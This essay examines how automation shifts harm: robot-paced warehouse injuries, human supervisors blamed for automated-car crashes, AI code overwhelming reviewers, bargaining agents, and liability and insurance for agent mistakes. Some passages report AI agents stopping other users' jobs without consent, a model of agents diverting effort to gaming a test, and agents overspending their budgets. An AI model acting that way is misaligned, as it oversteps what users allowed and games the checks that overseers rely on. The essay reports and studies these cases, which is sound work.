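All of these comparisons rely on Amazon's own injury records. Federal inspectors found 26 injuries missing from the records of its warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, over four months in 2015, and workers said supervisors discouraged them from reporting injuries. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) describes a survey in which more than two-thirds of Amazon's warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job. Some of that pain would never be recorded as an injury. Underreporting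 would distort the comparisons if it were more common at one kind of site than the other.

### Easier movements, repeated more often

Workers at traditional warehouses were expected to handle about 100 items an hour, while those at robotic ones had targets of up to 400, according to Carrier Management (2020). A simple formula shows how this could injure more people even if robots make the work easier:

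injuries per hour = items per hour × injuries per item

If a worker handles three times as many items and each is 41% less likely to hurt her, her injury rate rises by 77% (3 × 0.59 = 1.77). The real increase is probably larger, because strain builds up. Walking to the next shelf is tiring, but it gives a picker's arms and back a short break.

Candace Dixon, a stower at a robotic warehouse in California, had to scan and place an item every 11 seconds. She squatted to lift heavy products and climbed a stepladder to reach the top of 8-foot racks. When a rack was full, one robot took it away and another brought the next. Anway writes that Dixon had handled nearly 100,000 items in two months by the time she had bulging discs and chronic back pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job.

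The robots don't set these targets. Amazon's software times the gap between one item and the next, and records long gaps as "time off task". Managers can discipline or fire people who fall behind. Several former workers told Reveal that they broke safety rules to keep up, for example by jumping to reach the top of a rack instead of fetching the ladder. Teaching people to lift safely doesn't help much if lifting safely would make them miss their target.

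Project Elderwand, a 2021 internal Amazon study, estimated that pickers could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item takes one such movement, someone picking 100 items an hour makes 1,000 movements in a shift, well below that threshold. At 300 items an hour, a picker passes it after about six and a half hours, and at 400, in less than five.

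Robots can raise injuries per worker while lowering injuries per item. If each worker has 7% more injuries but handles two and a half times as many items, injuries per item fall by 57%. Amazon needs fewer workers for the same number of parcels, so fewer people are hurt, but those who keep the job are hurt slightly more often. The true reduction is probably smaller than 57% because many warehouse workers don't pick or stow.

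### Factories and robot-related deaths

Factory robots seem to have reduced physical injuries more clearly than Amazon's robots have. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared American areas with more and less exposure to industrial robots. Areas where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas differ) had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. A factory robot often takes over a whole dangerous job, such as welding, while Amazon's robots bring people more items to handle.

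However, the more exposed American areas also had more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. The people affected may have been those who lost their jobs or feared losing them, rather than those working beside the robots. The data cover whole areas, so they can't be used to separate these groups. In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues found that more exposed workers had less physically demanding jobs and less disability, with no significant effect on mental health. Germany's stronger job protection might explain the difference.

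Robots rarely kill people at work. Layne (2023) identified 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved a stationary robot that struck someone while operating under its own power. Many happened during maintenance, when a worker may have to go inside the cage that protects everyone else from the robot.

Experience doesn't always protect workers either. In 1984, an industrial robot pinned a die-casting operator against a steel safety bar and killed him, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. He had worked in die-casting for 15 years but had finished a one-week robotics course only three weeks earlier.

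A 2015 death in Washington State shows how a safety feature can endanger the person who responds when it stops a machine. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes a water-bottling company whose driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when something blocked their path. A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard an alarm and went to help. Investigators believe he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view, to pull out a piece of plastic. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically restarted, and the forks came down and crushed him.

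The manufacturer's instructions were to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Investigators recommended that employers write this into their procedures, train workers and carry out spot checks. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the worker remembering a step while an alarm is sounding. A forklift that stayed still until someone deliberately restarted it would protect him even if he forgot.

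Schoonover and colleagues also describe two workers who were badly injured by remote-controlled demolition robots. One bumped his controller against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. These robots had human operators, so the accidents are weak evidence about autonomous machines, but both men had to stand close to a heavy machine that could move unexpectedly.

It is hard to know how common such accidents are. Schoonover and colleagues explain that American injury records have no standard code for robots, so investigators in Washington State search its data for keywords. According to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, South Korea had 369 reported robot accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

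Even a perfect count of robot accidents would leave out most of the harm reported in the Amazon studies. Dixon's back injury would look like any other strain in the records, because no robot hit her.

### What happened when Amazon changed the work

The pandemic briefly changed the pace of work without removing the robots. In March 2020, Amazon stopped giving workers feedback on their speed and stopped penalising them for very low productivity. It brought back a revised system in October. Total injuries were 31% lower in 2020 than in 2019 at sites with robots, and 15% lower at sites without them. We would expect this if pace caused much of the difference in injuries between the two kinds of site.

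But Amazon made other changes in 2020. It offered unlimited unpaid time off until May, introduced social distancing and greatly expanded its workforce. Its own researchers studied the extra time off and a pause in discipline in Project Soteria. They found both policies reduced the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Company leaders refused, saying this might hurt productivity.

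These details come from a report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders. Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed". The committee also found that Amazon never adopted rules to keep pickers below Elderwand's limit of 1,940 movements. Amazon replied that the study had shown the proposed measure to be "ineffective", according to Silicon UK's *US Senate Criticises Amazon Over Warehouse Safety*. The measure may have been ineffective, but that doesn't show that exceeding the limit is safe.

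Amazon has put more effort into changing the movements themselves. Its software now places more items between a worker's mid-thigh and mid-chest, where they are easiest to handle. Robotic arms lift and sort packages, and newer ones called Vulcan handle items near the floor and at the top of the racks, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Dixon had to squat and climb to reach those places.

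Amazon now has more than a million robots, and its injury rates have fallen as it has added them. Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2025, recordable injuries per worker in its American warehouses fell by 39% and injuries with missed days fell by 79%. Worldwide, its rate of strains, sprains and similar injuries fell by 43%, though they still make up more than half of the total. Adding robots therefore doesn't have to increase injuries, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from robots, better workstations, training or changes in pace.

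Amazon's workers still had a high rate of serious injuries in 2023, at 6.1 per 100 workers compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* (2024). Amazon employed 35% of American warehouse workers but had 53% of the industry's serious injuries.

The type of injury has changed as well. The unions put Amazon's 2019 rate at 9.0 injuries per 100 warehouse workers, of which 5.1 caused missed days and 3.9 did not. If Amazon's reductions apply to those rates, by 2025 the total had fallen to about 5.5 and injuries with missed days to about 1.1, which leaves about 4.4 without missed days, slightly more than in 2019. Light duty can't explain the fall in the total, because an injury that puts someone on light duty is still recordable. But it may explain why nearly all of the improvement was in injuries with missed days.

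## Who is left with the hard cases and the blame when work is partly automated?

When Amazon's robots took over the walking, workers still did the reaching and bending. Partial automation can divide mental work similarly, leaving people with the unusual cases, the monitoring and often the blame.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why the work left after automation can be harder than the original job. Designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks they couldn't automate, which may be an arbitrary mix. She usually has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

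An operator who seldom controls a plant by hand gets out of practice. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a plant smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while beginners overshot and had to correct. After years of watching a machine run the plant, an expert may perform like a beginner. Yet she takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when controlling the plant takes the most skill.

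An operator who responds to a sudden alarm also has to catch up with what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but she has no time for that. The first people to supervise an automated plant could at least rely on skills from their years of manual control, but their successors may never learn those skills.

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. A machine that hardly ever fails may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice from real work.

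### How harder cases raise the error rate

When a machine takes over a worker's easy cases, her error rate can rise sharply even if she is as good at her job as before. Suppose she handles 1,000 cases a month and gets 50 wrong, but only 10 of those errors are in the 800 easiest cases. If a machine takes over those 800 and makes 4 errors, she is left with 200 cases and 40 errors. Her error rate rises from 5% to 20%, although total errors fall from 50 to 44.

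| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, before | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Worker, after | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Machine, after | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Both, after | 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |

A worker who has always got 20% of the hard cases wrong can still have a low average error rate if she also handles many easy ones. When the easy cases are automated, her average rises, and an employer who looks only at the average may conclude that she has become careless. A fair comparison would use the same kind of cases before and after automation.

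She makes fewer errors than before, but only because she handles fewer cases. Suppose the employer has two such workers, dismisses one, and gives the other all 400 hard cases. The two workers used to make 100 errors a month between them. Now the machine makes 8 and the remaining worker makes 80, so total errors fall by 12%, while her own rise by 60%, from 50 to 80.

In the one-worker example, the machine reduces errors by 6 a month, but lost practice could cancel that improvement. If the worker's error rate on hard cases rose from 20% to 23%, she would make 6 more errors a month.

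The machine in this example takes exactly the cases people find easiest. If it took 800 cases at random, the worker's error rate would stay at 5%. A real machine may also misclassify a hard case as easy, and then people might not look at that case until the harm is done.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are bad at monitoring, even though it sounds easier than handling hard cases. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. It is also contradictory for a company to install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator,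 then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

Drivers of Level 2 cars have a similar job. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people near Boston a Volvo for four weeks and filmed them on motorways. They could drive manually, use adaptive cruise control, or turn on Pilot Assist, which also kept the car in its lane. In the last two weeks, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely than when driving manually to take both hands off the wheel or do something distracting, such as handling a phone or eating.

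In two of the three groups, this behaviour became more common over time. The third group did it often from the start, even though a software update had given their cars more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. Their training had emphasised the system's benefits, which may have encouraged them to trust it. Drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist, perhaps on easy stretches where they would have felt free to look away anyway, but this explains the change over time less well.

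Some owners of partly automated cars expect far too much of them. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites a survey of owners of such cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

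### Do supervised cars crash less?

If partial automation prevented enough crashes, some inattention might be acceptable. So far, the evidence that it does is weak. IIHS (2024) described two studies of BMWs and Nissans, one of insurance claims and one of police reports. In the insurance study, Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction.

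In police reports, Rogues with the warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. But Cicchino found that the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was the same on slower roads, where the system does little. Better headlights probably explain part of the gap, since the differences were greatest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights.

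Neither study could tell whether the system was on when a car crashed. Suppose drivers use partial automation for 10% of their miles and it prevents 30% of the crashes in those miles. Total crashes would fall by only 3%, and researchers could easily miss a change that small in either direction.

The cars in these studies were from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may be better. The figures behind Lemonade's discount for Full Self-Driving suggest a large benefit, but they come from Tesla, and drivers choose when to use the system. The case for emergency braking is much stronger, perhaps because the driver doesn't have to supervise anything.

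### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software developers now supervise AI too. A developer normally submits a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that they should use AI to double their output of pull requests. By April 2026, their output had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of the requests as AI-written.

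The total number of requests grew 3.1 times over early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI to review the code as well.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

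People commented on about 67% more requests than before because the total number of requests grew so much, but about nine times as many requests had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but she approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Approving a request this way may take only a moment, but it makes her partly responsible for code she may hardly have read.

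Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But reversals don't capture bugs nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had an unlimited AI budget and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical.

The study's evidence that reviewers have more to check is stronger than its evidence that their cases are harder. AI-labelled requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than similar-sized requests by the same developer, which could mean they were more difficult. But He and colleagues did not measure difficulty directly, so we can't tell whether AI reviewers took the easy cases. Many developers both write and review code, so some of those with more to review also benefit from writing faster.

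Surveys of developers had similar results, though they measure opinions rather than workloads. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users reported that AI had not reduced the time they spent on reviews, but some still thought the trade-off worthwhile. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI reviewers did not find it easier to keep up. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code. This spares reviewers the work, but customers may then be the first people to discover a mistake.

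### When automation reduces the checking

In medical image reading, AI can reduce people's workload without making them miss more. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored mammograms for breast cancer risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, while two radiologists read every image in the comparison group. Among the first 80,000 women, split almost equally between the groups, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the comparison group, with similar false-alarm rates.

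The software in the trial sorted a fixed number of images, so radiologists could spend more of their time on the women at highest risk. The coding tools instead produced more work for people to check. AI that produces new work can overload the people who check it, even if each piece is as good as before.

In customer support, AI has helped less experienced workers the most, according to research that He and colleagues cite. The AI in that research suggested replies to staff, who still handled the conversations. A chatbot that answered the easy questions by itself would instead leave staff with a harder mix, as in the example with 1,000 cases.

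### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this as a metaphor for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation at her expense. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its summary of Elish's idea that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

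Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) uses airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for all of it, and courts have consistently upheld this. The newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in a fatal Uber crash.

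### The Uber safety driver

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what both of them, the car and Vasquez, did in the last few seconds:

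- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car detected Herzberg. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the supervisor take over.
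- About 1 second before impact, Vasquez looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and phone records showed that her phone had been streaming a video throughout. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

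Uber had removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, although Volvo's simulations suggested the braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber also assigned one supervisor to each car and filmed them, but managers rarely reviewed the videos.

In March 2019, Arizona's Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found no basis for criminal charges against Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). It had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Vasquez, the car's safety driver, was later charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

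Her case only partly fits Elish's description. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't fully explain her inattention either, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes. But Uber had far more control than she did over the software, the emergency braking and the working conditions, and only she faced criminal charges. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family, though, and withdrew more than 90 test cars from Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

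### Real duties and predictable lapses

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. The prosecutor's point is a serious objection to treating supervisors mainly as scapegoats. A supervisor who accepts that job can prevent a death by doing it, and a rule that excused her whenever the machine also failed would give her less reason to pay attention.

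But a supervisor's lapse can deserve blame and still be predictable to her employer. Suppose a company's supervisors look away 5% of the time, and its cars need a person to intervene once every 10,000 miles. If the two are independent, a car will need intervention while its supervisor is looking away about once every 200,000 miles. Punishing the supervisor after each crash might reduce the 5% somewhat. The company can also add a second supervisor, check the videos, restore the emergency braking or improve the software.

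After the crash, Uber let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system, stopped delaying the car's response to emergencies, and programmed the software to expect that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. These changes could protect a pedestrian even when the supervisor looks away.

### A later crash in San Antonio

In February 2024, a driver was traveling hands-free at about 75 mph in San Antonio, using Ford's BlueCruise, when his car hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. Neither he nor the car braked. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. Moments earlier, the driver of a Chevrolet had swerved around the Honda, so an attentive person could probably have avoided the crash.

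The NTSB investigation found that the Ford's driver was looking at the car's screen and relied too much on the automation. Ford had installed a camera to check that drivers watched the road, but each brief glance forward reset the warning timer, so the driver could look away repeatedly without watching the road long enough to notice a hazard. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave his inattention as the probable cause and the system's failure to respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

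Unlike Vasquez, the Ford driver had chosen to use the system for his own convenience. He clearly had a duty to watch the road, but Ford could have designed its monitoring to detect a pattern of short glances. The NTSB recommended that change. It also cited evidence that drivers pay more attention when they share the steering with the system, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described would stay in practice by controlling the plant themselves.

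Eight days later, another driver using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. The BlueCruise driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. This is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone, because she would have deserved much of the blame in any car. But Ford's system allowed hands-free driving at that speed in a work zone.

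The crashes in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia killed four people, all outside the supervised cars. The supervisors had minor injuries or none. When supervision fails, another person can be hurt or killed while the supervisor faces the legal consequences. Supervisors can die too, as a Tesla driver did in Florida in 2016 when his car hit a truck while on Autopilot.

Courts sometimes divide the blame between the human supervisor and the manufacturer. Prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people. But in a Miami civil case over another Autopilot crash that year, Tesla had to share responsibility with the driver.

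## Do software agents shift losses onto people and firms without them?

A robotaxi that avoids a crash protects both its passenger and the other driver, but when a program bargains for a better price, its user may gain only what the other party loses.

But bargaining also determines whether a deal happens at all. People often fail to agree on deals that would have suited them both, and an agent may complete more of them. If a lamp is worth $10 to its owner and $20 to a buyer, a sale creates $10 of value, which the price divides between them.

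| | Chance of a sale | Price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people bargain | 50% | $15 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 50% |
| Seller's agent gets $17 | 90% | $17 | $6.30 | $2.70 | 30% |
| Seller's agent gets $18 | 90% | $18 | $7.20 | $1.80 | 20% |

At $17, the buyer gets a much smaller share of the gains but is slightly better off than before, because more sales go through. At $18, she is worse off, although the total gain is just as large.

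### Fast and slow traders

Financial markets have the longest record of programs trading with slower participants. A trader who posts an offer to buy or sell has to honour it until she cancels it. Suppose she offers 1,000 shares at £10.00, and news arrives that makes them worth £10.02. If a faster firm's order reaches the exchange before her cancellation does, she sells the shares for £20 less than they are worth. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The fast firm can do this with public information because the exchange handles orders one at a time, so a tiny lead is enough.

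Ordinary market data show who won these races but not who lost them, because they leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that include those attempts, covering 43 trading days in 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had an average of 537 races a day, and the winner typically led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

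Six firms won 82% of the races. They accepted about 80% of the offers traded in races but had posted only 42% of them, so on balance they took other firms' outdated offers. Many of those other firms also use software, so the divide is mostly between fast and slow software rather than between software and people.

The average race was worth about £2. Together, the races cost as much as a 0.0042% tax on all trading would, or about £4 on £100,000 of shares. Traders who post offers can recover their expected losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which passes the cost on to investors who never took part in a race. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating from Britain, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4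 billion depending on how they define a race. They think this matters to large investors but is too small for ordinary households to worry about.

Electronic trading has also made trading cheaper overall than when people on trading floors handled orders, so investors can lose a little to fast firms and still pay less than they used to. Exchanges could preserve most of this saving and remove the races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at once.

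### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Language models can now bargain over everyday goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without asking for their approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

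Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market to test whether the choice of model mattered. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% or 13% per item. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

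People exchanged goods only in an all-Opus market, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. But the participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Unlike a driver whose car has been hit, a buyer with a weak agent may never learn that she overpaid. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices.

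Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models bargain over electronic devices, vehicles and property in *The Automated but Risky Game*. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Sellers with weaker models got prices 7–14% lower than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, and buyers with weaker models paid 1–2% more. These averages mostly reflect property, because the average price was about $1.4 million.

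Zhu, Sun and colleagues say the weaker sellers earn 7–14% less, but that is the drop in sale prices, so profits would fall by more. For example, a dealer who buys a car for $16,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000 loses half her profit if the price falls by 10%.

Some agents lost their users' money largely through their own mistakes. The weakest buyer exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. Other agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Today's models should make fewer of these mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, in simulated supply-chain negotiations, more capable models captured more value and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. But a better agent may not get its user a better price if the other side's agent has improved as much.

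Both sides had agents in all three experiments, so the results show what can happen to people with weaker agents, but not to people without agents. Someone who bargains for herself might do better or worse than Haiku.

### An agent that helped the other side

In one experiment, people bargaining without an agent's help benefited when other players used one. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Players took turns proposing trades, which the other two could accept or decline. In one of their three games, players could let an AI delegate act for them. When others used the delegate, the gains of players without its help rose by 21.6%.

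The delegate helped them by proposing trades that created more value than the trades people proposed themselves. Players could also turn down any offer. But players chose whether to use the delegate, so the games in which they used it may have differed in other ways. Only 19% preferred the delegate, while 44% preferred an AI that gave advice and left the decision to them.

The two bargaining studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different games. In the 2025 study, whatever the buyer saved, the seller lost, while in the chip game a good trade could make both players much better off. Agents are therefore most likely to help people who don't have them where many good deals would otherwise be missed. Agents are most likely to hurt these people where the deal would happen anyway and only the price is undecided, as in a race to buy shares from a slow trader.

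### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents can also compete for something their users share, such as a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups where each user had their own agent with groups where one agent, the coordinator, served everyone. The study tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of those settings, when the separate agents could message each other.

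| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it often arrived after that agent had ordered.

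Many agents in larger groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The group gained while the person whose job was stopped lost out, which is similar to the risk transfer Koopman and Widen describe.

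Better instructions removed much of the loss. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator, but agents belonging to strangers may have nobody to give them common instructions.

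These experiments show that a whole group can lose when its agents coordinate badly. They don't show whether losses shift to people without agents, because every user had one. The clinic case comes closest to showing such a shift, because an urgent booking could take away another patient's routine appointment, but the score doesn't separate the two patients' losses.

### Why firms may check too little

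When a firm's agent makes a mistake, a customer or another firm may bear the cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will therefore use too many unchecked agents. They measure the resulting harm as

harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that the firm can reliably check, and τ measures how closely the agents follow what people want, from 0 to 1. The firm chooses how much to spend on checking so as to minimise

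cost of checking + ℓ × harm

The "priced liability wedge", ℓ, is how much of the harm the firm pays for through legal claims, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation. If ℓ is close to zero, more checking costs the firm money and saves it almost nothing.

Suppose a firm's agents do 1,000 tasks, 10% of the results are harmful (τ = 0.9), and the firm checks 60% of them. Then 40 harmful results go unchecked (0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000). If each costs other people $1,000, the total harm is $40,000. Checking 80% would halve the harm, so the extra checks would be worth doing if they cost $5,000. But a firm that pays for only a tenth of the harm would save only $2,000, so it wouldn't do them. It would have to pay for at least a quarter of the harm to break even.

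Competition can make this worse. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careful firms lose business to cheaper ones, much as good cars disappear from Akerlof's used-car market. Firms can also cut costs by using AI to check AI, but a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will approve the same mistakes, so the firm will seem to be checking more than it is.

Catalini and colleagues present a theory and don't measure ℓ or the harm in any real industry. They assume that people's capacity to check work will grow much more slowly than AI's capacity to produce it. Better tools could weaken that assumption, since AI can reduce how much people need to check, as with the medical scans discussed earlier. The model also adds up harm across the economy without separating harm to the firm's customers from harm to bystanders.

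*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a loss that can hit many firms at once. AI agents divide computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. The more they divert to that task, the more likely the loss becomes. Investors ignore their effect on this risk, so they may build too much AI capacity. If the loss occurs, workers lose the same proportion of their income as the owners, although only the owners decided to invest in AI.

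Market prices give some protection in this model. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. The agents value profit as well as the unauthorised task, so they divert less to it. In Pinter's example with two industries, investors build too little AI in one of them. A general limit on AI could therefore do harm, even if unchecked agents impose costs on other people.

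### When insurance pays, and when it doesn't

Insurance could protect people harmed by agents and make firms pay for the risk through their premiums. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by simulating 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making the firms' decisions. The firms could adopt AI and, in half of the runs, insure themselves against its mistakes. To estimate how often AI fails, the researchers had an agent carry out office tasks such as editing documents and deleting files.

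With insurance, 84% of firms were using AI at the end of the simulations, compared with 75% without it. The average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. But Yuan and colleagues ran only three pairs of simulations and held moral hazard and adverse selection constant. Real firms might check their agents less once they have insurance, and the firms with the riskiest agents might be the most eager to buy it.

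The headline results also describe only the firms that use AI, not the people their agents might harm. If each firm's agents did as much harm to outsiders as before, the additional adoption would raise total harm to outsiders by about 13% (84.4 ÷ 75.0). Liability cover could compensate the victims, but it wouldn't prevent the additional mistakes.

Insurers are both withdrawing cover for AI and selling new kinds. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the insurance data company Verisk that exclude harm caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The clauses are optional, so their effect depends on how many insurers adopt them. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for legal claims over AI tools that perform badly.

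An AI exclusion in a firm's insurance policy doesn't cancel the firm's legal responsibility. Suppose a small firm's agent makes a mistake that costs a customer $500,000. The firm is liable but has only $100,000. If its policy covers the claim in full, the insurer pays, and other policyholders share the cost through their premiums. If the policy excludes AI, the firm pays $100,000 and goes bankrupt, and the customer is left with a $400,000 loss, even if she has never used an AI agent. She could try to claim from the AI's developer or from her own insurer. If nobody is legally responsible and she has no insurance, she bears the whole $500,000.

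A firm with so little money also has less reason to check its agents. It would bear at most a fifth of the harm, and in the earlier example a firm had to bear at least a quarter before it would pay for the extra checks. Governments could require such firms to carry insurance, as many American states do for robotaxi companies, but this would work only if insurers were willing to sell it.

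## Is it fair to reduce total harm if some people end up bearing more?

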